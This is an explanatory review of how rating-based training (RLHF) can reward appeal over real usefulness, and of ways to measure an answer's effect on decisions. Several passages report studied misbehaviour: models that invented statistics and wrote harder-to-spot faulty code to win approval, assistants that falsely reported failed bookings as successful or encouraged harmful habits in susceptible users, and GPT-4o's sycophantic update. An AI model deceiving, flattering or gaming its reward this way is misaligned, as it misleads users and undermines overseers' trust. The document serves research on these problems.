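Suppose an answer's rating is its value plus its appeal. Value is how much the answer improves the reader's decision, and appeal is everything else raters respond to, such as a confident tone. The two vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An assistant writes 100 answers to the migraine sufferer's question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating.

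If the developer could see value directly, the best answer would have a value of about 2.5, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But he sees only ratings. Their variance is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes their standard deviation about 1.41 and the top rating about 3.55. Regression gives the average value of answers that have a particular rating r:

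E(value | rating = r) = r × Cov(value, rating) / Var(rating)

The covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, is 1 here. The slope is therefore 1/2, and the chosen answer has an average value of about 1.8. The other half of its rating is appeal. Appeal averaged 0 across the 100 answers, but choosing by rating tends to pick an answer with a lot of it. The reader still gets most of the possible benefit.

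Now suppose appeal has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with value. This could happen if the most useful answers contained things people would rather not hear. The variance of the ratings is 1 + 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before. But the covariance of value and rating is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the slope is −0.25 and the top-rated answer has an average value of about −0.9. The reader would do better with an answer picked at random. The developer couldn't detect this from the ratings, because their distribution is exactly the same in both cases.

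Choosing from more answers makes the difference larger:

| Answers to choose from | Value if the developer sees value | Value if appeal is independent | Value if appeal opposes value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −1.1 |

The last column requires quite extreme conditions. Appeal has to vary more than value, and with these standard deviations the correlation has to be below −0.5. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer if it was truthful, so ratings probably rise with value for most requests. The opposed case is more plausible for some questions, such as those from a mistaken user who wants agreement.

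The calculation also assumes normal distributions, a single selection and a fixed relationship between value and appeal. Training a model usually involves many small adjustments, which can produce answers quite unlike the ones the raters compared.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that selecting harder for a score can help at first and hurt later. This could not happen if the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure were fixed. Human ratings would have been too expensive for their experiment, so they used a large reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised answers for the small models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score for the same answers rose and then fell, a pattern called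 reward over-optimisation.

One of their methods works like the example above: a model writes n answers, and the small reward model picks one. The large model's score for the chosen answer followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, which grows slowly with n, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would typically write. The researchers fitted α and β to the data. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

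Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the small reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may score an extremely long answer highly even though the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

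*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In the paper's theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

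They tested the formula's dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the rater. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest model. In one version they added random mistakes that changed about a third of the labels, and the best achievable score still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

More data can therefore make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that raters share. In both experiments the large reward model stood in for the rater and its score counted as the truth, so the researchers measured only how far the small model departed from that score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a real rater's choice can also differ from what she wants, for instance when an answer only appears to do what she asked.

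### More approval without more correct answers

Researchers need real people and questions with known answers to measure raters' errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and compared people's judgements of the answers before and after training.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which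 version of the model had produced an answer.

The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one built from human judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, which resembled the simple checks the students tended to run.

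| | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Questions, judgements of arguments | Programs, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 41%, 48% | 43%, 59% | 31%, 46% |
| Wrong answers they approved, before and after | 47%, 70% | 41%, 65% | 30%, 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so training had added appeal but almost no value, as in the earlier example. After training on judgements of arguments, evaluators were wrong 59% of the time about questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

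The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Most of them made more mistakes when judging output from the trained models, which means the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the original model's, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. For one problem, its faulty program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58% and was easier to recognize as wrong.

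When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem. But the models had only about seven billion parameters and dated from 2023 or early 2024, and three minutes is a short time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words). Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests is also likely to produce programs that pass easy tests and fail harder ones. The results from Chatbot Arena votes are more relevant to ordinary assistants because developers use votes of this kind.

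### Raters who see only part of the work

More time wouldn't have helped the evaluators if they couldn't see what they needed to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation produces the same log as no attempt at all.

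Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A working program is worth 6 to the user, a failure she knows about is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. The average outcome is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 if the assistant reports errors and 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 if it hides them.

A rater who sees nothing in the log about the program has to guess what happened. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant didn't try, she values the log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Her average rating for hiding errors is then 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and training on her ratings will favour it, although honest reporting is worth twice as much to the user as hiding errors. Honest reporting would get the higher average rating only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 80%.

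Lang and colleagues name two things that can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the model makes the rater overestimate the results more than she otherwise would. In overjustification, it gives up some real benefit so that she underestimates them less. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An assistant could similarly pad an answer about magnesium with studies that reassure a rater but make the migraine sufferer hunt for the warning about kidney disease.

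The paper proves that training on ratings produces at least one of these two problems if the behaviour that gets the best ratings isn't the best behaviour and the best behaviour doesn't get the best ratings. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and a rater whose view is limited but not random. It doesn't show how often ratings differ from real results.

Developers could correct for a rater's limited view if they knew what she believed when she saw each log. In small simulated tests, this correction led to the best behaviour in three cases out of four. But in some situations, even perfect knowledge of her beliefs leaves several possible explanations for her ratings, and some of these lead to bad behaviour. Developers also don't usually know what a rater believes about things she can't see.

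### Training on users' feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a test much like the hidden installation error. A simulated user asked an assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see this. The user tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the assistant often falsely reported that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

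In another setting, users described a harmful habit to an assistant acting as a therapist. At first, all the users rewarded the assistant for encouraging the habit, and it learned to do so. When the researchers had only 2% of users respond this way, the assistant learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. A test that averages over all users could easily miss harm to so few. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little difference between the models before and after training.

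The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in data from ordinary safety training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking case, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

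Williams and colleagues used language models to play all the users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their experiments therefore show what training on gameable feedback can do, but not how many real users would reward the resulting behaviour. The researchers argue that a small minority is enough to produce it, provided the assistant can recognise those users from what they write.

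### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

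OpenAI normally trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

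The new model mostly did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users could hardly have corrected the error, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery with higher ratings, they will do so in a trial as well. OpenAI published no figures separating the effect of adding these ratings from the effect of the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

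OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might capture some regrets that an immediate rating misses, but it still measures satisfaction. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the company's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training reward aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy.

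### Combining ratings with other signals

Training on ratings has also produced large benefits, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The original GPT-3 often didn't do what people asked, so training could improve it a lot before appeal became a problem. Even in the first calculation above, ratings that were half appeal gave about 70% of the possible benefit.

Adding a second signal can help even when the ratings point the wrong way. Take the case where appeal opposes value, and suppose the developer adds a correctness check whose score equals the answer's value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. He picks the best of 100 answers by the total

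score = rating + w × check

| Weight on the check (w) | Average value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.7 |
| 2 | +1.3 |

Whether the reader gains or loses depends on the weight. If a developer using a weight of 2 adds more signals that reflect users' approval, the check counts for less and the chosen answers get worse, even though the check itself hasn't changed. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation of how its main signal lost influence, though the company hasn't published its weights.

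Correctness checks work best when a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and much of computer programming. They can be incomplete, like the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and, like correctness labels on web pages, they don't cover advice that depends on the person. Written principles can cover such advice, for example with a principle that the model should ask about other medicines, but a rater or another model still has to judge whether an answer follows them.

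### Current models

Recent evidence suggests that language models are still sycophantic. In tests for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it and, on average, agreed with and flattered participants. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend could easily be due to chance, so the problem doesn't seem to be getting much worse or much better.

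The same study suggests that sycophancy may not change what people decide. The researchers created chatbots that were more sycophantic than any of the models they tested, and even these didn't make participants' choices more polarised. People may discount flattery or already have made up their minds. But polarisation is only one possible harm, and an answer could fail to correct a mistake without increasing polarisation.

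Anthropic's own tests give a more favourable picture of its models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, and that its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. Each figure comes from about 4,000 automated test conversations. Anthropic counts only excessive praise, agreement or apology that the user didn't ask for, so a model could score well and still give a one-sided list of considerations.

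These results don't establish that training on ratings is the cause, because a model can also pick up agreeable habits from the text it learned from before anyone rated its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how preference training can strengthen the tendency. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, summarises the paper as finding that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons, so RLHF doesn't always make a model more agreeable. Similarly, the sign of the slope in the first calculation depends on how appeal and value vary together.

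*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a remedy that prevents agreement with the user from increasing during training but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. Developers can restrict an error this way only if they know about it. Agreement is fairly easy to recognise in an answer, but someone would have had to check the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment against the passage to detect them.

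## How can an answer's effect on decisions be measured?

An answer's effect on a decision is the difference between how the decision turns out when someone reads it and how the same person's decision would have turned out with another answer or none. Let Y be the decision outcome, scored 1 if the migraine sufferer decides correctly and 0 if she doesn't:

effect = Y(with this answer) − Y(with the alternative)

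An answer has no effect if it leaves a person's decision unchanged, just as information has no value if it can't change a decision. The measured effect also depends on what the answer is compared with. An assistant could lead someone to a better decision than her own guess would, but a worse one than the search engine she would otherwise have used.

Researchers can't observe what the same person would decide after each of two answers, because she can't unread the first one. They can only estimate the average effect in a group, by comparing people who got one answer with people who got the other. This works if the two groups would otherwise have done equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who choose to use an assistant are better informed, and would decide correctly 60% of the time without it, compared with 50% for everyone else. A useless assistant would then appear to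 raise the rate of correct decisions by 10 percentage points. If researchers assign the assistant by coin toss, both groups will have about the same mix of knowledge, illness and caution, including traits nobody measured.

An average can still hide opposite effects. If an answer corrects ten people in 100 and misleads another ten, its average effect is zero.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

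A cheaper method is to ask people a question, let them search and then ask again. McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013), in *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, had 110 primary care doctors answer 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments twice. In between, nearly all of the doctors searched the medical database PubMed on four of the questions, two they had answered correctly and two they had got wrong. Half of the searches, chosen at random, went through a filter that favours studies with sound methods, and the doctors didn't know which ones.

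Correct answers rose from 50% to 61.4% with ordinary PubMed and from 50% to 59.1% with the filter. Someone who tested only the filter would have reported a gain of 9 points, but the filter did no better than ordinary PubMed. The 2.3-point difference between the two has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so it doesn't show that the filter is worse.

The doctors also answered the remaining questions again without searching for them. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often answers changed.

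| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 39% (84 of 218) | 18% (41 of 222) |
| Not searched | 10% (35 of 368) | 6% (44 of 746) |

So about a third of the losses after searching, and a quarter of the gains, would probably have happened without searching. The remaining losses support the finding by Westbrook's and van der Vegt's teams that searching turns some right answers into wrong ones.

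The "before" score can also mislead. The doctors had answered 62% of all the questions correctly at the start, but the researchers chose the searched questions so that only half of the first answers were right. If the doctors had changed their answers at the same rates as on the unsearched questions, that 50% would have risen to about 52% without any searching. The same thing happens when a company tests an assistant on people who have just made a mistake, since some of them would have corrected it without help.

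Even the unsearched questions are an imperfect comparison, because doctors who searched also spent more time thinking about the question, and that alone might have changed some answers.

### From set questions to real decisions

In the simplest trial, researchers choose questions with known answers, randomly assign each participant to one assistant or another, and count correct decisions. This can show that one assistant causes more correct decisions than another, and it needn't cost much. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their trial of plans, which recorded 4,388 attempts.

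Researchers can score people's answers instead of judging them by the quality of their searches. *Factors Associated with Success in Searching MEDLINE and Applying Evidence* (2002), for example, found that neither the precision nor the recall of students' searches was associated with whether they answered clinical questions correctly. But scoring requires questions with settled answers, so it can leave out controversial ones, which may be where doctors need the most help. McKibbon and colleagues wrote 24 questions from recent systematic reviews and dropped any that practising doctors found too easy, too hard, irrelevant or controversial, which left 14.

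Scenarios come closer to a decision. Researchers describe a situation, a panel agrees beforehand on the right action, and participants decide what to do and what to tell the assistant. This let Bean and colleagues see users leaving out symptoms, which a test with ready-made questions would have missed. A written scenario is still easier than real life in one way, because its writer has already picked out the facts that might matter.

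Participants in a scenario also face no consequences for their decisions and may have more time than they would at work. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, the protocol for a trial with time limits, mentions an earlier study in which doctors took an average of 13 minutes per question. A search engine that helps doctors when they can spend 13 minutes on a question may not help them during a short appointment.

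In a field trial, researchers randomly give real users one assistant or another and record what they do. The users have their own needs and live with the results, but researchers see much less. A company can easily assign two versions of an assistant at random, but its logs won't record whether a user took magnesium. Users also consult other sources, which shrinks the difference between the groups. *Translating Clinical Questions by Physicians Into Searchable Queries* analysed real searches from randomised trials of a medical search engine, but didn't assess how the answers affected patients, and the clinicians had probably looked up some of their questions elsewhere. Researchers also can't ethically give real patients advice they know is wrong, though they can use such advice in invented scenarios.

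Any of these designs can include a later follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues had to contact people again after two to three weeks to find out whether they had followed advice. For magnesium, a follow-up at three months would be more informative, but more people would drop out and other events would have more time to affect them. Dropout distorts the results most when the answer itself causes it. If people misled by assistant B stop replying, B will look better than it is, and random assignment at the start can't correct that.

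### Pluye and Grad's four levels

Pierre Pluye and Roland Grad, who study family medicine at McGill University, developed a questionnaire that follows information from a search to a patient. Pluye, Granikov and colleagues (2014), in *Development and Content Validation of the Information Assessment Method for Patients*, describe its four levels of outcome:

- situational relevance: the information serves the purpose of the search
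- cognitive impact: the reader learns something, for example, or feels reassured
- use: the reader applies the information
- health benefit: someone's health or care improves as a result

In their model, each level is necessary for the next. If a leaflet covers the migraine sufferer's blood-pressure tablets, she may learn that magnesium could interfere with them, ask her pharmacist about it and avoid a problem.

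Much information never reaches the later levels. In *Physicians’ Assessment of the Value of Clinical Information* (Grad, Pluye and colleagues, 2011), 41 family doctors received handheld computers containing a medical reference. Over an average of 320 days, they ran 2,131 searches and rated 83% of them. They achieved at least one purpose in 76% of the rated searches. Of the pages they rated, they used 52% for a particular patient. A doctor's report of having learned something new by itself made it less likely that she had used the page for a patient. A test of what people learn from an answer could therefore be a poor guide to what they do with it.

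The drop was steeper when health professionals received summaries of evidence that they hadn't searched for. *Disseminating health evidence summaries to increase evidence use in health care* reports 5,379 assessments in which they judged the information relevant to at least one patient. They intended to use it for a specific patient in 2,036 of these assessments (38%), and to manage that patient differently in 721 (13%).

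Pluye, Grad and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical vignettes*, tracked searches through to their effects on patients. Thirty nurses, trainee doctors and pharmacists ran 793 searches for treatment recommendations. Interviews identified 130 cases in which they had clearly used the information for a particular patient, and in 46 of these they saw a benefit to the patient. Patients became better informed in 28 cases, avoided an unnecessary or inappropriate intervention in 25, and improved in health in six, with some cases having more than one benefit.

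These studies can show where information stops being useful, which helps researchers decide what to measure in a trial. They can't show an effect on patients, because the searchers judged the benefits themselves and nobody knows how the same patients would have done without the search. The questionnaires also cover intentions and expected benefits, so a reader who trusted the shop's page on magnesium could truthfully say that it was relevant, taught her something, would change what she did and should improve her health. Grad and colleagues suggest checking such reports against medical records, which would replace opinions about health with measurements, but researchers would still need a comparison group.

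A later review, *Health outcomes of online consumer health information*, adds a fifth level for effects on health services, such as whether information prompts or prevents a visit to the doctor. This outcome could matter for an assistant that reassures people, because some people who skip a visit after being reassured needed to see a doctor.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 50% of people decide correctly with the current assistant, and a developer wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

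n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect (0.05) and p is the average of the two percentages (0.525). The 1.960 limits the chance of finding a difference when the assistants are equally good to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total.

| Correct decisions in the two groups | People per group |
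|---|---|
| 43% and 65% | 80 |
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,570 |
| 50% and 52.5% | 6,280 |

The first row matches the difference between no search results and mostly correct ones in Pogacar's experiment. Most updates to an assistant probably have much smaller effects, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

A rise of 5 percentage points means one extra correct decision for every 20 people, which would be worthwhile in an assistant with millions of users. But many conversations in a field trial involve no decision. If only one participant in ten faces a decision that the answer could affect, the overall rise is half a percentage point, and the trial needs about 157,000 people per group. Researchers can get by with far fewer participants if they recruit people who are about to make the decision being studied.

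Asking each person several questions also reduces the number of people needed, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, eight answers from one person provide as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 4.7, answers from different people. The trial would then need about 330 people per group. McKibbon and colleagues also used repeated questions, but got only 440 of the roughly 1,000 searches they had calculated they needed to detect a 5-point difference.

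### When a rating can replace the outcome

Ratings would avoid most of this expense if they were a valid surrogate for an answer's effect on decisions. They could fail as a surrogate even if people who rate an answer highly also decide better, as the following invented example shows.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated high | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions after a high rating | 80% | 65% |
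| Correct decisions after a low rating | 60% | 45% |
| Correct decisions overall | 70% | 61% |

The assistant with the better ratings leads to worse decisions, even though with each assistant people decide correctly 20 percentage points more often after an answer they rated high than after one they rated low. If the developer combines the data from equal numbers of users of each assistant, 71% of decisions are correct after high ratings and 56% after low ones.

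The ratings would be a valid surrogate if people who gave the same rating decided equally well with either assistant. If B's users, like A's, had been right 80% of the time after high ratings and 60% after low ones, B's overall figure would have been 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76%, 6 points higher than A's. But B's users do 15 points worse at each rating, so B's overall figure is 9 points lower than A's. This could happen if B's confident tone raised the ratings of its answers without making the answers more useful.

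A small trial would probably favour the wrong assistant. By the formula above, it takes about 40 people per group to show that B has higher ratings, and about 440 to show that A leads to better decisions.

To find out whether assistants with better ratings also produce better decisions, developers need trials that record both ratings and decisions for several assistants. Even then, the result may not hold for a new assistant, especially one trained to get high ratings. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, such training increased approval of the models' answers but hardly made the answers more correct, so the same level of approval was then weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

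### Simulated users

A language model can play the user at a fraction of the cost of recruiting people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups acted as customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, and dealt with the same AI agent, a version of GPT-5.2.

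The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with people. These simulated users tended to give all the details at the start and complained less, which made the agent's job easier. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. More capable models didn't reliably simulate people more realistically. Instructions based on these findings made some of one model's behaviour more lifelike but reduced its overall resemblance to people.

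An inflated score matters less if the developer only wants to know which of two assistants is better, provided that simulated users inflate both scores equally. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the errors varied with the task and the person. They tested an agent on 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that its success with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With Americans it averaged 45%, but the gaps were larger on some groups of tasks. On the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 31% of the time, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39%. Some of this could be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated attempts at each.

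The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%), and the simulated users' results differed more from the Black speakers' results. A developer who relied on simulation could unknowingly choose an assistant that serves some users badly.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more favourable evidence from 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Simulated users given a profile of a person's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. But they were predicting ratings, and in the two-assistant example, accurately predicted ratings would still favour B. To predict decisions, a simulated user has to misunderstand, overlook and trust things as people do, whereas the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' experiment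 were much better than people at naming a relevant condition.

Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults and narrowing down a long list of designs. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes testing whether they are suited to this by checking if they reproduce the known ranking of several search systems. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

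### Decisions without an agreed right answer

A panel can't mark the migraine sufferer's choice right or wrong, because whether to take magnesium for a modest chance of fewer headaches depends on what she cares about. Researchers could instead ask her months later whether she regrets her choice. In decision theory, regret is the payoff of the best available option minus the payoff of the one chosen. In the earlier example, her regret is 10 if the tablets fail, even though taking them after a "yes" from the 80% source was a sensible choice.

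Bad luck of this kind evens out between large groups assigned at random, so average regret can still be used to compare two assistants. A bigger problem is that she doesn't know how she would have done without the tablets, so the regret she reports is partly a guess. An assistant that keeps telling her she chose well could lower her reported regret without improving anyone's choices.

Another approach is to record her goals before she reads an answer. She might write that she wants no more than two attacks a month and no stomach trouble, and say how much each matters to her. Three months later, someone who doesn't know which assistant she used scores how far she has achieved her goals. The goals should describe results and leave the means open. If her goal were to find the right dose of magnesium, an answer that correctly sent her to a doctor instead would count as a failure. Even well-chosen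 goals can be a poor standard if they omit a risk she has never heard of.

Users' judgements of whether an assistant succeeded can also differ from the result of an automatic check. For the customer-service tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study, the check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected result. Users judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The users may have missed a wrong entry in the database, and the check may have rejected an acceptable solution. The two measures also assess different things, because a correct refusal under company policy passes the check but leaves the customer without what she asked for.

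For tasks without a clear answer, Balepur and colleagues suggest bringing in experts, such as teachers for questions about learning. They also warn that an assistant built only to be helpful could become paternalistic. A doctor might reasonably consider an answer successful if it persuades the migraine sufferer to try a stronger preventive drug, while she might prefer more headaches and fewer side effects. A larger trial won't settle which of two assistants is better if one does better by the doctor's standard and the other by hers.

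## Can models be trained on consequences instead of ratings?

A trial that compares two assistants by what people decide can need thousands of participants. Training takes feedback on tens of thousands of answers, so developers can't wait to see the outcome of each one. Researchers have looked for training signals that arrive sooner than real outcomes but are harder to get just by pleasing the user. One approach is to simulate what happens after the user acts on an answer, and only then collect the rating.

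### Rating an answer after its outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is shopping. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about three models. The chatbot has a list of each model's features, which the customer can't see. Feedback then takes four steps:

1. The customer asks the chatbot questions.
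2. She decides which television to buy, or to buy none.
3. A world model, which is a program that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. For instance, she may find that her new television doesn't have 8K.
4. She rates the chatbot.

Ordinary RLHF differs only in that the customer gives her rating straight after the first two steps. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. It compared the service in two shops each time, and the researchers trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

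### Why false hopes stop paying

Let U be how well things go for the user after the conversation. The two kinds of rating approximate different averages of U:

foresight value = average U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average U, given what the world model predicts

The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too hopeful, but it can't influence the world model's predictions this way if the researchers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

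Liang and colleagues score a purchase −1 if the item lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the customer needs 8K and none of the three televisions has it, buying nothing scores highest. A suitable item's score is the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
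|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K (false) | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

A customer who believes a chatbot's false answer about a product thinks she has found a bargain, so she rates the answer highly if asked right away. Once she knows the outcome, she rates it lower than a true answer. In one test like this, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K when they didn't, while one trained on ratings made with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

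Training can still discourage lies when the world model is wrong. If the model gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, buying it has a hindsight value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than buying nothing. But if the model puts the chance above 50%, the value is positive and training will reward the lie. Hindsight simulation removes the chatbot's influence over the prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction accurate. The simulated customer also remembers the conversation when she gives her rating, so the chatbot's charm may still raise it.

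In simulated tests of the small model Llama-2-7B, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true score of customers' purchases fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings raised satisfaction to only 0.41, but the true score was 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the world model with Llama-2-7B itself, which predicts outcomes less accurately, so even a fairly poor world model was good enough for this task.

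### A test with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature, ask about prices or make a decision. Ten people in each scenario used the model trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

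| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop that looked only at first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, although customers of one did much worse. Those customers would have done better on average by buying nothing, which scores 0. First ratings also correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight model but not for the other, so training on immediate ratings seems to have made them less informative.

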